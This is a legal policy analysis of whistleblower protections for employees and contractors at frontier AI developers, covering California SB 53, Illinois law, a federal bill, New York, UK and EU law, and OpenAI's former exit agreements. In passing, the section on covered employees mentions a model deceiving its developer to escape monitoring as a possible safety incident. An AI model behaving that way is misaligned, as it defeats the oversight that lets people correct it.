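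This test is harder to apply to rare catastrophes, since Chambers won mostly on harms that had already happened. The 2008 decision withholds protection where harm could result only under "speculative or improbable conditions", and a company could quote those words against an employee who puts the chance of disaster at 1%. The employee's best reply is probably the reactor example, in which the Senate report treats a warning about a poor cooling system as a clear case for protection, even though such a system may never cause an accident. The Federal Circuit also cited an earlier case in which an employee objected to making staff without suitable training responsible for transporting nuclear weapons safely. Her detailed allegations were enough for the case to proceed, though the court had not decided whether she was right.

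The emphasis on timing gives employees an incentive to delay a warning, because a danger reported six months before a launch may seem remote. If they wait until the final week, the danger is immediate but little time is left to fix the model.

In a case about violent patients, the Merit Systems Protection Board held that the prospect of bodily injury to hospital staff was a serious enough danger. Other decisions that the Federal Circuit listed in 2010 concerned sandblasting that made a worker cough up blood and body armour too weak for the mines that soldiers would face. None of these decisions required a danger to dozens of people.

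New York courts have also protected warnings about relatively ordinary dangers. The New York Appellate Division's *Quirk v. Emergency Housing Group* (2003) had required proof of an actual violation that also endangered the public, but the legislature removed that requirement in 2021. Pospis Law's *First Department Reverses Dismissal of NY Labor Law § 740 Whistleblower Claim* (2024) quotes a decision about a hotel worker who had complained of a blocked fire exit and open windows without safety bars. His inability to prove a violation would have defeated his claim under the old rule, but the amended statute requires only a reasonable belief.

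The New York Appellate Division's *Lawlor v. Wymbs, Inc* (2023) concerned a worker who objected in June 2020 when his employer let a visitor in without a mask. The judges thought it "hardly" speculative that this exposed staff and their families to a deadly virus, and they did not rely on anyone having caught it. They decided only that the claim could go forward, but the case suggests that a New York employee can warn about a danger before anyone suffers harm.

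### Health, safety and national security in other laws

Whistleblower statutes rarely define public health or public safety. In decided cases, health dangers include infection and toxic materials, while safety dangers include road accidents, crime and violence at work. New York's Section 740 (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*) covers both kinds of danger and sets no minimum number of victims. It also protects an employee who objects to a dangerous practice or refuses to take part in it. A safety researcher in New York who refused to approve a launch might therefore be protected for refusing, as well as for any report.

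National security is separate from physical harm, because a foreign state can gain a military advantage without injuring anyone. SB 53 mentions national security only as a reason to keep information confidential, and section 740 doesn't mention it at all. The bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 1792, lists it with public health and public safety but doesn't define it. In *Cole v. Young* (1956), a case about dismissing federal employees, the Supreme Court limited the term to activities directly concerned with the nation's safety rather than its general welfare. A court following this reading would probably accept a warning about a foreign army obtaining a powerful model but reject one about the country falling behind in commercial AI.

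A theft provision in S. 1792 would protect reports of any security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire AI technology at or beyond the state of the art. The reports would be protected even if no theft had occurred and nobody had been harmed.

The bill's other definitions are broad but have two limits. First, the bill would protect a report that a company had failed to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. If an employee reported a danger before managers had any chance to deal with it, the company might argue that it had not yet failed to respond. Second, the only legal violations the bill covers are violations of federal law, so a company that broke its California framework would commit an "AI violation" only if its conduct also broke a federal rule or left a serious danger unaddressed.

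Some AI employees already have federal protection because their employers work for the government. Section 4712 of title 41 of the US Code protects employees of federal contractors and grant recipients, and section 4701 of title 10 protects employees of Defense Department and NASA contractors. Both cover reports of gross mismanagement or legal violations connected with a contract or grant, and reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of casualties.

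These laws could apply to several leading developers, because the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. The statutes do not expressly require the danger to arise from the contract, although an employer could argue that Congress did not intend to regulate a contractor's entire business. Both statutes exclude disclosures about work for the intelligence agencies, where some of the most serious national security concerns might arise.

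The UK act covers danger to the health or safety of "any individual", so one potential victim is enough. It also covers crimes and breaches of legal obligations by anyone inside or outside the company, in Britain or abroad. A worker can report foreign hackers who steal a model, because that is a crime, even though the act has no separate category for national security.

The British test is also difficult to apply to uncertain harm. The worker must reasonably believe that the information tends to show that someone's health or safety has been, is being or is "likely" to be endangered. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a case about a future breach of a legal obligation, the Employment Appeal Tribunal read "likely" as more probable than not. A catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening is not likely in that sense, but the worker could argue that exposing people to a 1% chance of death already endangers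 them. In *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal also required enough specific facts to show the kind of wrongdoing or danger that the worker alleged. This requirement resembles the distinction in the Chambers case.

EU law protects reports of breaches rather than dangers, but the AI Act's duties are so broad that an employee who believes a provider has ignored a serious danger can often report it as a breach. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include foreseeable large-scale harm to public health, safety and fundamental rights. They must also report serious incidents and keep their models adequately secure. The Whistleblower Directive also treats conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach, so a meaningless risk assessment might qualify even if the paperwork is complete. The Directive leaves national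 security to the member states.

### Five concerns under each law

The table shows how these laws apply to five concerns. The entries are for cases where the employee has specific evidence, the company knows about the problem and has not fixed it, and the law covers both the employee and the employer. The Illinois entries about frameworks apply from 2028.

| Law | Help with a biological weapon | Cyberattack directed by a human user | Mental-health harm spread over many users | Theft by a foreign state with no injury | Misleading published safety claim |
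|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and Illinois, danger | Yes, if expert-level help could harm more than 50 people in one incident | No, if the user meaningfully supervises the attack | No | Only if it creates a risk of a listed catastrophe | Not by itself |
| California and Illinois, violation | If the company broke its framework or misled the public about the risk | If the company broke its framework | Unlikely, since frameworks address catastrophic risk | If the company broke security promises in its framework | Yes, if it concerns catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework |
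| S. 1792 (proposed) | Yes | Yes, if it endangers public safety or national security | Probably | Yes | Only if it breaks federal law |
| New York, section 740 | Yes | Yes, if it endangers health or safety | Probably | Only if the company broke a law or the theft endangers the public | If it breaks a law, such as the ban on deceptive business practices |
| Federal contractor laws | Yes | Yes, if it endangers health or safety | Probably | Only if it endangers the public or involves a breach related to the contract | Only if it breaks a law related to the contract |
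| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes, because the attack is a crime | Yes | Yes, because the hacking is a crime | If it breaches a legal obligation |
| European Union | If the provider failed to assess or reduce the risk | If the provider failed to assess or reduce the risk | Possibly, if the risk is systemic | If the provider's security was inadequate | If it breaches the AI Act or consumer law |

The contrast is sharpest for mental-health harm. An employee may be unable to identify a victim and have only data showing that more users are in distress after an update. But Chambers did not name the victims of the parkway accidents either, and an increase in accidents was enough. In California, the harm falls outside the danger ground because it arises from many separate conversations and fits none of the three kinds of behaviour. An employee there would have to find a violation of another law, such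 as the state's 2025 statute on companion chatbots, which requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

In California and Illinois, the definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "storage" of a model. An employee worried about theft by a foreign state could therefore argue that careless storage is a danger because it might let a hostile state use the model to develop weapons. This is the best argument on the danger ground, but it depends on what the thief might do later. It would usually be easier to show that the company had broken a security promise in its framework, which must describe how it protects unreleased weights.

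### Can employees judge the thresholds?

Luskin calls the thresholds arbitrary and hard to prove, and expects companies to contest every qualification in court. The Institute for Law & AI fears that the thresholds will deter whistleblowers because AI risks are new and uncertain, which makes the exact harm very hard to predict. An engineer may know that a safeguard fails without knowing whether the failure could injure 5 people or 500. The number depends on who exploits the failure and how quickly others respond, which the engineer's tests may not measure.

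The case for thresholds is that weak reports can do harm. Officials who must read hundreds of minor complaints may miss an important one, and few of them can evaluate a frontier model. Ganz and Koch noted that the California Attorney General's office was still hiring an AI expert when they wrote. Reports can also reveal trade secrets, security weaknesses or information that would help someone misuse a model. The California Legislature exempted employees' reports from public records requests because their contents could "threaten public safety".

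The argument about secrets is weaker than it appears, because SB 53 protects disclosures to government authorities and certain people inside the company, and gives no express protection for going to the press. More importantly, the same thresholds apply when an employee warns a manager, who may already have access to the information, so secrecy cannot justify leaving that employee unprotected.

A law can discourage weak reports without using casualty numbers. The Chambers decisions excluded vague predictions by requiring specific facts and a plausible link to harm. A numerical threshold also excludes well-supported warnings about smaller dangers. That would be easier to defend if the only aim were to limit the state's workload, but an agency can give a minor report low priority without allowing the employer to dismiss the person who sent it.

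The standard of "reasonable cause to believe" addresses part of the criticism, because employees don't have to prove that a catastrophe would have happened, or even that the danger was real. For federal employees, the Federal Circuit asks whether a disinterested observer could reasonably reach the same conclusion from the facts that the employee knew or could readily find out. Chambers's experience in public safety supported her belief about the accidents, and a biosecurity specialist's judgement should carry similar weight. But an employee who ignored a successful retest in a shared folder would be in a weaker position, because that result was easy to find.

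California's rule requires whistleblowers to have reasonable cause to believe that a risk is foreseeable and material. Luskin overstates this burden in suggesting that they must show that it is. S. 1792 sets a similar standard, protecting reports of what a person "reasonably believes" to be a violation or security lapse, although Luskin says it requires only good faith.

The standard mainly helps when the scale of harm is in doubt. If tests show a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, an observer could reasonably expect more than 50 casualties without calculating anything. If a flaw might disrupt one hospital, the employee needs some basis for expecting harm on that scale, such as evidence that hundreds of hospitals use the same system. The standard gives little help with the definition's limits on what the model does. An employee who knows that a person is closely directing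 a cyberattack can't reasonably believe that the attack lacks human oversight, however many people it might hurt.

SB 53 lets covered employees use a large developer's anonymous reporting channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but it protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an employee could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under this section if the company punished them. An employee who is unsure how large a danger is would therefore do well to check whether the company has also broken its framework or made a misleading statement, since reports of those violations do not depend on how many people might be hurt.

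## Who is protected and which contracts cannot silence them

Some protections depend on a person's job, so two employees who give the same warning about the same model can have different rights. Contractors often have fewer rights than employees. Even an employee with full protection may have signed a contract that appears to forbid the warning.

### Two tiers of employee

In California, any employee may report a violation of SB 53. The Legislature confirmed that the state's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers breaches of the new law. An accountant who finds that managers hid a critical safety incident can therefore take the evidence to the Attorney General. But SB 53 does not protect the accountant for reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. It protects such reports only when they come from covered employees, whose jobs must make them responsible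 for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of a critical safety incident.

The new Illinois law uses the same definition, but the accountant would be better protected in Illinois because the state's general Whistleblower Act still applies. Since January 2025, that act has protected any employee who believes in good faith that an employer's practice poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. The employee doesn't have to work in safety, and there is no minimum number of victims, so the act covers much of what the new law's narrow definition of catastrophic risk leaves out. The new law still gives the employees it covers some extra protections, including an explicit ban on contracts that block their reports.

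### Who counts as a covered employee

The Institute for Law & AI describes a narrow and a broad reading of the definition. The narrow reading covers only a company's safety team, or perhaps only the members who work on catastrophic risks. Because many jobs help to prevent a critical safety incident in some way, the broad reading could cover a large share of the staff. The Institute thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety probably qualify, but that a court may have to decide.

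A biology tester who measures whether a model can help someone make a pathogen should qualify on either reading, because the tester assesses a catastrophic risk, and harm resulting from that risk is a critical safety incident.

A security engineer who guards model weights has a good argument for protection in California, where the employment provisions cover theft of weights that causes loss of property. The company might reply that it still has the original weights and so has lost no property, but the thief could use the model to steal from other people. In Illinois, where property loss is not enough, the engineer would have to connect the job to physical harm. An engineer who also runs the systems that monitor a model has another argument in both states, because a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. On the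 narrowest reading, neither engineer is protected, because both work in the security department.

A product manager who sets launch dates and chooses features probably doesn't qualify. One who also decides which safeguards a product needs or which customers may use a risky feature might, since that is arguably managing the risk. Knowing about a danger is not enough to qualify. If a product manager learns in a launch meeting that a safeguard has failed and that the company intends to release the model anyway, California law would protect the manager only for reporting a violation, such as the company breaking a promise in its framework.

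The wording and purpose of SB 53 favour a fairly broad reading of which employees it protects. The definition includes "managing" and "addressing" as well as "assessing", and the legislature told courts to construe the act liberally. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the definition excludes thousands of low- and mid-level staff, but the statute contains no test of rank, so a junior tester can qualify even though a vice-president of sales does not. The best argument for a narrower reading is that the legislature chose this definition over a wider one, which would have been pointless if nearly everyone still qualified. A court might decide that the definition covers employees whose assigned duties concern at least one of the listed incidents.

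A frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice in the workplace or by sending each of them a written notice every year. An individual notice may help an employee tell whether they are covered, because the company has to decide who should receive one and would struggle to argue later that a recipient was not covered. An employee who receives no notice may still be covered, because the definition depends on the job.

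### Contractors and outside testers

Early drafts of SB 53 protected employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 removed the last three groups, less than four weeks before the governor signed the bill. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, the change left auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) without the bill's protection.

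Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details of the late changes, and his office declined to say who took part in the negotiations. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, explained the changes by saying that AI companies had worried whistleblowers would expose trade secrets and damage the companies' reputations. Gandhi thought that protecting more people would lead to more unfair reports.

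The argument about numbers is somewhat persuasive, since contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. The argument about secrets is weaker, because a contractor's report to the Attorney General reveals no more than an employee's would. The experts Governor Newsom consulted recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees.

The exclusion matters for releases because SB 53 relies on outsiders. A large frontier developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and disclose the extent of their involvement when it releases a new model. Yet if an outside tester tells the state that the company ignored an alarming result, the company can end the contract and refuse access to its next model. For a small evaluation firm that depends on a few developers, this could be a more serious threat than a lawsuit. The Institute for Law & AI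 says evaluation providers have no protection under SB 53 even for cooperating with a government investigation.

Some people a company calls contractors may legally be employees. For most purposes, California's Labor Code treats a paid worker as an employee unless the company proves that it does not control the work, that the work falls outside its usual business, and that the worker has an independent trade or business. A freelancer who spends a year testing models under a manager's direction should count as an employee, because testing models is part of an AI developer's usual business. The code has exceptions for certain professions and for contracts between businesses, so a consultant with several clients may not be an employee.

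A tester at an evaluation firm is usually the firm's employee, not the developer's. California courts have applied section 1102.5 to reports about wrongdoing by people other than the employer, so the firm could not lawfully dismiss a tester for reporting that a developer had broken SB 53. But that section does not prevent the developer from dropping the firm, so the firm may discourage its staff from reporting.

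### Former staff, applicants and relatives

Other laws cover more people. The table compares them with the AI-specific clauses in California and Illinois. Each law's other conditions still apply.

| Law | Contractors | Former staff | Job applicants | Relatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and Illinois, AI clauses | No, unless they are legally employees | Unclear | No | No |
| S. 1792 (proposed) | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
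| Defence-bill amendment (proposed) | Yes | Probably, since its text is nearly identical to S. 1792 | Probably not | Probably not |
| New York, section 740 | Yes, if they are individuals and not employers themselves | Yes | No | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes, including staff of subcontractors and suppliers | Yes | Yes, for information learned while applying | Yes, if they could suffer retaliation through their work |
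| United Kingdom | Many, including agency workers | Yes | Generally no, outside the health service | No |

S. 1792, the bill before the U.S. Congress, already covers current and former contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues present contractor coverage as an improvement in the defence-bill amendment. The bill also forbids blacklisting, so a developer could not retaliate against a former employee by warning other companies not to hire them.

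S. 1792 has a gap for testers at evaluation firms because it defines an employer as someone who pays an individual for work. A developer that hires a freelance tester fits this definition, but one that pays a firm, which then pays its own testers, may not. The tester could bring a claim against the firm, but the developer could argue that it never employed the tester and was free to take its business elsewhere.

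The EU directive also protects organisations that a whistleblower owns, works for or is otherwise connected with through work, and it counts early cancellation of a contract for goods or services as retaliation. An evaluation firm that lost a contract because one of its testers reported a breach of the AI Act could therefore have a claim of its own. Member states had to write these rules into national law, so the procedure varies between countries.

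British law protects agency workers and many people who contract to do work personally, but a consultancy cannot bring a whistleblowing claim as a company. In *Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council* (2025), the Court of Appeal confirmed that the law does not generally protect external job applicants. This matters in the AI industry, where a few companies recruit from each other.

Relatives need protection because both partners in a Bay Area couple often work in AI, as the Institute for Law & AI points out. The Institute says that SB 53 does not cover family members. SB 53's own clauses don't, but section 1102.5 already forbids employers from punishing an employee because a family member reported a violation of law. As worded, this should protect couples even if they work for different companies. It doesn't protect them when the report concerns a danger that breaks no law.

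### How the computing threshold affects coverage

A company with even one model above 10^26 training operations is a frontier developer and falls under the AI clauses in California and Illinois. On 26 January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers. Developers usually keep their training figures secret, so the count relied on public information and was not a legal finding. Anthropic had described itself as a frontier developer a month earlier, when it published its compliance framework for SB 53.

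In December 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year used less than 10^26 operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes reinforcement learning, as the state thresholds do.

Anthropic's staff may still be protected. The word "most" allows for a model above the threshold, and the statement covered only models released in 2026, not earlier or unreleased ones. A commenter on the LessWrong post guessed that the company's largest models had exceeded 10^26. Anthropic's description of itself as a frontier developer would also be useful evidence for an employee, although the description alone does not make it one.

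The figures affect what employees can report. Suppose a large developer trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations last year and has now trained a new one from scratch with 6 × 10^25. In California, a covered employee can still report a catastrophic danger from the new model, although it is below the threshold. But SB 53 requires a framework only for models above the threshold. If managers skip a safety test on the new model, they may not have broken the law, and an employee outside the safety team may have no violation to report.

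The framework duty would apply if the developer had instead built the new model by training last year's model further. The law would then add the two amounts of compute, for a total of 2.6 × 10^26.

An employee at a company that has never crossed the computing threshold has no rights under the AI clauses, however dangerous the company's models are. An employee who honestly but wrongly believes the company has crossed it is probably not protected either. The "reasonable cause to believe" standard applies to what the employee's information reveals, but the ban on retaliation binds only companies that are in fact frontier developers. The employee might have to sue and demand the training records to learn whether the company is one. General laws such as section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 avoid this problem because they have no computing threshold.

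Developers are learning to build capable models with less computing power, so a fixed threshold may exclude more and more of them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the threshold of 10^26 FLOPs had already left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026, although McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. The EU already uses 10^25 as its default test for models that pose systemic risk. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the state's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

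### OpenAI's exit agreements

AI companies give staff access to valuable secrets, so nearly all require confidentiality agreements, which forbid sharing private information. A non-disparagement agreement goes further and forbids even true criticism based entirely on public facts.

Until May 2024, OpenAI employees who left the company risked losing their equity unless they promised never to criticise it. OpenAI paid staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of its profits, and for many people these were worth more than their salary. The exit papers gave them 60 days to sign a release containing the promise if they wanted to keep units they had already earned. William Saunders, a safety researcher who left in February 2024, told a Senate hearing that the agreement also forbade people to reveal that they had signed it, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

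Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign. The vested equity he stood to lose made up most of his family's wealth. Sayidali and colleagues valued it at nearly $2 million, and The New York Times at about $1.7 million.

Vox revealed the terms on 17 May. The next day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He apologised for the provision and said he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' units. The company could also exclude people from the organised sales in which staff turned their units into cash, so a former employee could keep the units but have no way to sell them.

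On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units and released them from their non-disparagement promises, except where the company had made the same promise in return. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. Kokotajlo no longer had to choose between the money and the right to speak. Press coverage, rather than a court or regulator, brought about the change.

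Like OpenAI, Anthropic had included non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, which McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024. Anthropic was removing them from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

That month, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices financial markets. They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them give up their right to the rewards the SEC pays for useful tips. They also objected that the non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the SEC. The whistleblowers asked the agency to fine OpenAI for each unlawful agreement and make it tell current and former staff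 about their rights. OpenAI replied that its policies protected lawful disclosures and that it had already changed its exit process. The whistleblowers' claims were allegations, and the SEC does not ordinarily confirm that it has received a complaint.

### Contract terms that the law overrides

The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011. The rule forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a form that threatened staff with discipline if they discussed internal investigations without the legal department's approval. The agency had no evidence that the form had stopped anyone from contacting it. In 2023, it fined Monolith Resources, a private company, $225,000 for making departing staff give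 up whistleblower rewards. OpenAI therefore could not have defended itself on the grounds that its shares were not publicly traded or that no employee had been silenced.

The rule covers contractors as well as employees, but only for communications with the SEC about securities law. An unsafe model is not in itself a securities violation, but the rule might cover a report about one if the company had told investors it tested every model thoroughly while knowing it did not.

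The California and Illinois clauses fit AI safety better. A frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report that the AI law protects. It also may not enter into a contract that stops a covered employee from using the state's general whistleblower statute. A clause requiring covered employees to get the company's permission before contacting the Attorney General would violate these bans. The bans do not mention contractors, so an outside tester's confidentiality agreement remains in force unless another law overrides it.

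Neither state's law mentions equity, but SB 53 bans retaliation in general terms, and cancelling someone's shares because of a protected report is an obvious example. The San Francisco Public Press's conclusion that SB 53 does not address the kind of threat Saunders described therefore seems too pessimistic. The newspaper cites a sentence in SB 53 under which a fall in the value of equity is not a loss of property, but that sentence helps define what counts as catastrophic damage and does not let a company confiscate an employee's shares. Timing is a more difficult problem, because companies usually present these terms when people leave, and a developer could argue that a former employee is no longer a covered employee.

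S. 1792 would avoid that argument because it explicitly covers former employees and bars any contract or condition of employment from waiving its rights. The ban extends to agreements that require arbitration, in which a private decision-maker hears the dispute instead of a court. Such agreements don't stop an employee from reporting a danger, but arbitrators' decisions usually remain private, so they can keep the dispute from customers, journalists and other regulators who might have learned of the original warning from a judge's published ruling. SB 53 contains no similar ban. California would have had difficulty adding one, because federal law generally overrides state restrictions on arbitration agreements, and in 2023 a federal appeals court blocked an earlier attempt by the state.

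In Britain, any contract term that prevents a worker from making a protected disclosure is void. The EU directive prevents employers from using contracts or arbitration agreements to remove its protections.

The American rules would still not have fully protected Kokotajlo, who wanted to warn the public. They protect reports to particular recipients, so a company may be able to enforce a non-disparagement clause against an employee who criticises it in an interview. A California statute goes somewhat further. Since 2022, it has required separation agreements that restrict what a worker can say about workplace conditions to let the worker discuss unlawful acts in the workplace. An employee could argue that breaking SB 53 is such an act, although the legislature was mainly concerned with harassment and discrimination. The statute would not help someone who thought a model was dangerous but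 lawful.

### Secrets an employer may still protect

A company can sue over stolen trade secrets even without a contract. However, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 makes whistleblowers immune from federal and state trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also use a secret in a court filing if they file it under seal. Contractors and consultants have the same immunity, which makes it one of the few protections available to outside testers. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. If they don't, they cannot recover extra damages or legal fees under the act from a worker who received no notice.

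The phrase "violation of law" leaves a gap. An employee who sends the Attorney General confidential test results showing that the company broke its framework should have immunity under the federal act, but the act does not apply if the results show a catastrophic danger and no violation. A covered employee who is sued over a report protected by SB 53 could argue that the lawsuit is itself retaliation. This is a good argument, but the employee would have to litigate the case to make it, and a contractor could not make it at all.

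Companies can still protect most of what they consider valuable. Employees may not give model weights, source code, training methods or customer data to a rival, or publish them because they disagree with a release. The federal immunity does not excuse employees who open files without authorization. It covers trade-secret claims but not every breach-of-contract claim, so an employee who copies an entire database to prove one skipped test is taking a risk. Providing only the test result, the relevant page of the framework and the messages that show who knew would be safer.

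None of these laws permits an employee to give classified information to someone without clearance. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A secrecy clause in a defence contract could therefore override California's protections for an employee who works on a military model.

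## Reporting inside the company

California and Illinois require large frontier developers to let covered employees report a danger or a violation anonymously through an internal process. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted OpenAI as the only publicly known developer large enough to fall under California's rule. xAI probably qualifies too now that it is part of SpaceX, because the revenue test includes affiliates. Anthropic also appears to consider itself a large developer, since it has published the kind of framework that only large developers must write.

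### One report and its timetable

Suppose a biology tester in San Francisco discovers that a model's safety filter fails far more often than the summary for executives suggests. The tester submits the test logs through the anonymous channel on 2 October, before the launch on 20 October. To use the channel, the tester needs only a good-faith belief that the logs indicate a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law.

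The company must then update the tester every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. It therefore needs a way to write to someone whose name it doesn't know, such as a password-protected mailbox. The first update could arrive on 2 November, 13 days after the launch.

Both states also require the company to share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once each quarter. Read literally, the rule would let a company that last did this on 1 October wait until 31 March, because that date falls in the next calendar quarter. Directors might then first read the warning more than five months after the launch. The company may tell them sooner. Neither state requires it to delay the release while a report is open.

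Reports that accuse an officer or director of wrongdoing are an exception. The Illinois General Assembly provided that the duty to share "shall not apply with respect to that officer or director", and California's wording is almost identical. Read literally, this means the company doesn't have to show the accused person the report, but still may. It also doesn't prevent an accused executive from supervising the investigators. The exception applies only if the employee alleges wrongdoing, so a tester who believes the chief executive hid the failures should say so explicitly.

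### Why it matters that directors see the report

An executive who wants to launch a model often controls what the board hears about it. The quarterly rule lets directors get information without relying on that executive. At OpenAI, where the board can reverse a release decision, a director who read the tester's logs could ask for a delay or a new test.

Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to explicitly approve a Risk Report when a comparison with rivals' risks plays a major part in the company's decision to go ahead. An employee who knew the comparison was wrong could therefore warn people whose approval the executives need. But Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, not with each model, so this requirement does not give the board and the trust a veto over every release.

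Directors also have a personal reason to take reports seriously. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who knowingly ignore clear warnings of lawbreaking. Such suits rarely succeed, but a director who had received a written warning would find it hard to claim ignorance.

Directors may still side with the chief executive, who usually has a seat on the board. Other directors may represent investors who want the launch to go ahead. The directors will also read the company's response alongside the employee's report, and staff who answer to the chief executive may have written that response.

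### What the laws leave to the company

Neither state defines the "reasonable" internal process it requires. The Institute for Law & AI worries that a company could put the process under its in-house lawyers or an executive whom employees might want to report. Company lawyers owe their duty to the company, so the lawyer who receives a complaint may later help defend the company against the person who made it. Attorney-client privilege can also keep the lawyers' notes out of a retaliation case, although it doesn't protect the underlying facts.

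The laws do not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, and doing so may be easy. If six people ran the biology tests, a report about those tests narrows the search to them, and records of who opened the logs could narrow it further. The Institute points out that a company makes identification easier if it lets only covered employees use the channel.

An employee who reports a concern is harder to identify when more colleagues have the same information. Anthropic promises to give unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, so any of them could have written a complaint about a claim in one of the reports. A tester whose complaint relies on unpublished logs is easier to identify because fewer people have seen them.

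Enforcement is another weakness. Illinois can fine a large developer for a misleading safety statement, a missing audit or a breach of its own framework, but not directly for failing to run a reporting channel. The state might be able to fine a company for running a channel badly if the company had described the channel in its framework.

The lack of a duty to delay a release is easier to defend. If every report paused a release, any covered employee could temporarily block one, and a mistaken report could cost the company millions of dollars. A narrower rule could require directors who are not accused to read any open report about a model before its release. The company would still decide whether to release the model, but the rule would prevent the five-month wait in the example.

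### Good faith and reasonable cause

Illinois copied California's rule that an employee needs only good faith to submit a report, but is protected from retaliation under the AI clauses only if they had reasonable cause for their belief. A company may therefore have to investigate a report and send monthly updates to someone whom those clauses would not protect from dismissal.

Illinois employees may be able to fall back on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which requires only good faith if they report the danger to a supervisor, principal officer or board member. A report to an anonymous hotline is less certain to qualify.

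Having two standards makes some sense, because reading a mistaken report is much less of a burden on a company than defending a lawsuit. But the higher standard discourages people from reporting early, when the evidence is incomplete and the company still has time to repeat a test. A legislature could fix this by protecting any good-faith use of the internal channel, while still requiring reasonable cause for reports to outsiders.

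### What the companies' own policies offer

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services to the company. They can report anonymously through an Integrity Line that the compliance team manages, and OpenAI says it cannot use the line's metadata to identify them.

OpenAI's response depends on how it classifies the report. It investigates reports of misconduct, including intentional violations of its AI safety policies, and aims to acknowledge these reports within two business days. A broader category, "AI Safety Concerns", includes weak safeguards, gaps in launch processes and noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework. The compliance team and subject experts review these concerns, but OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. They check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information.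 They can take the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee, or conclude that the company is already handling it properly.

This review is useful when executives have not seen the failed tests. It is much less useful to an employee who thinks the executives saw the results and made the wrong choice. An employee with evidence that managers deliberately skipped a test should therefore describe the omission as an intentional violation, which OpenAI's policy treats as misconduct.

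At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployment decisions and also receives reports that the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy, so an employee could be complaining to the person who approved the release. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, wrote in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) that reports originally went to this officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned the officer's own conduct.

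By July 2026, Anthropic had improved on this by letting staff choose between recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member, though not necessarily one independent of management. Anthropic also promises to update the board quarterly on all noncompliance reports, and promptly if it substantiates one that involves a material safety risk.

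Anthropic's published policy is narrower than OpenAI's. In its *Transparency Hub*, Anthropic describes an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It uses a different framework to comply with California law. AIWI noted in December 2025 that Anthropic handled other legal violations under policies it had not made public.

The other four companies have disclosed less. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compiled its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Google DeepMind had no public policy of its own and relied on the reporting channels in Google's Code of Conduct. xAI told the Institute that its unpublished policy applied only to its own employees, according to *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025). Meta had not published its whistleblowing policy by late January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands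 Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, lets employees use the company's existing channels to report concerns about the framework.

| Company | Who may report | Who receives reports | Anonymous reporting | Breaches of the safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Employees, contractors and others providing services | Managers or the compliance team; also HR or Legal for misconduct | Yes | Yes |
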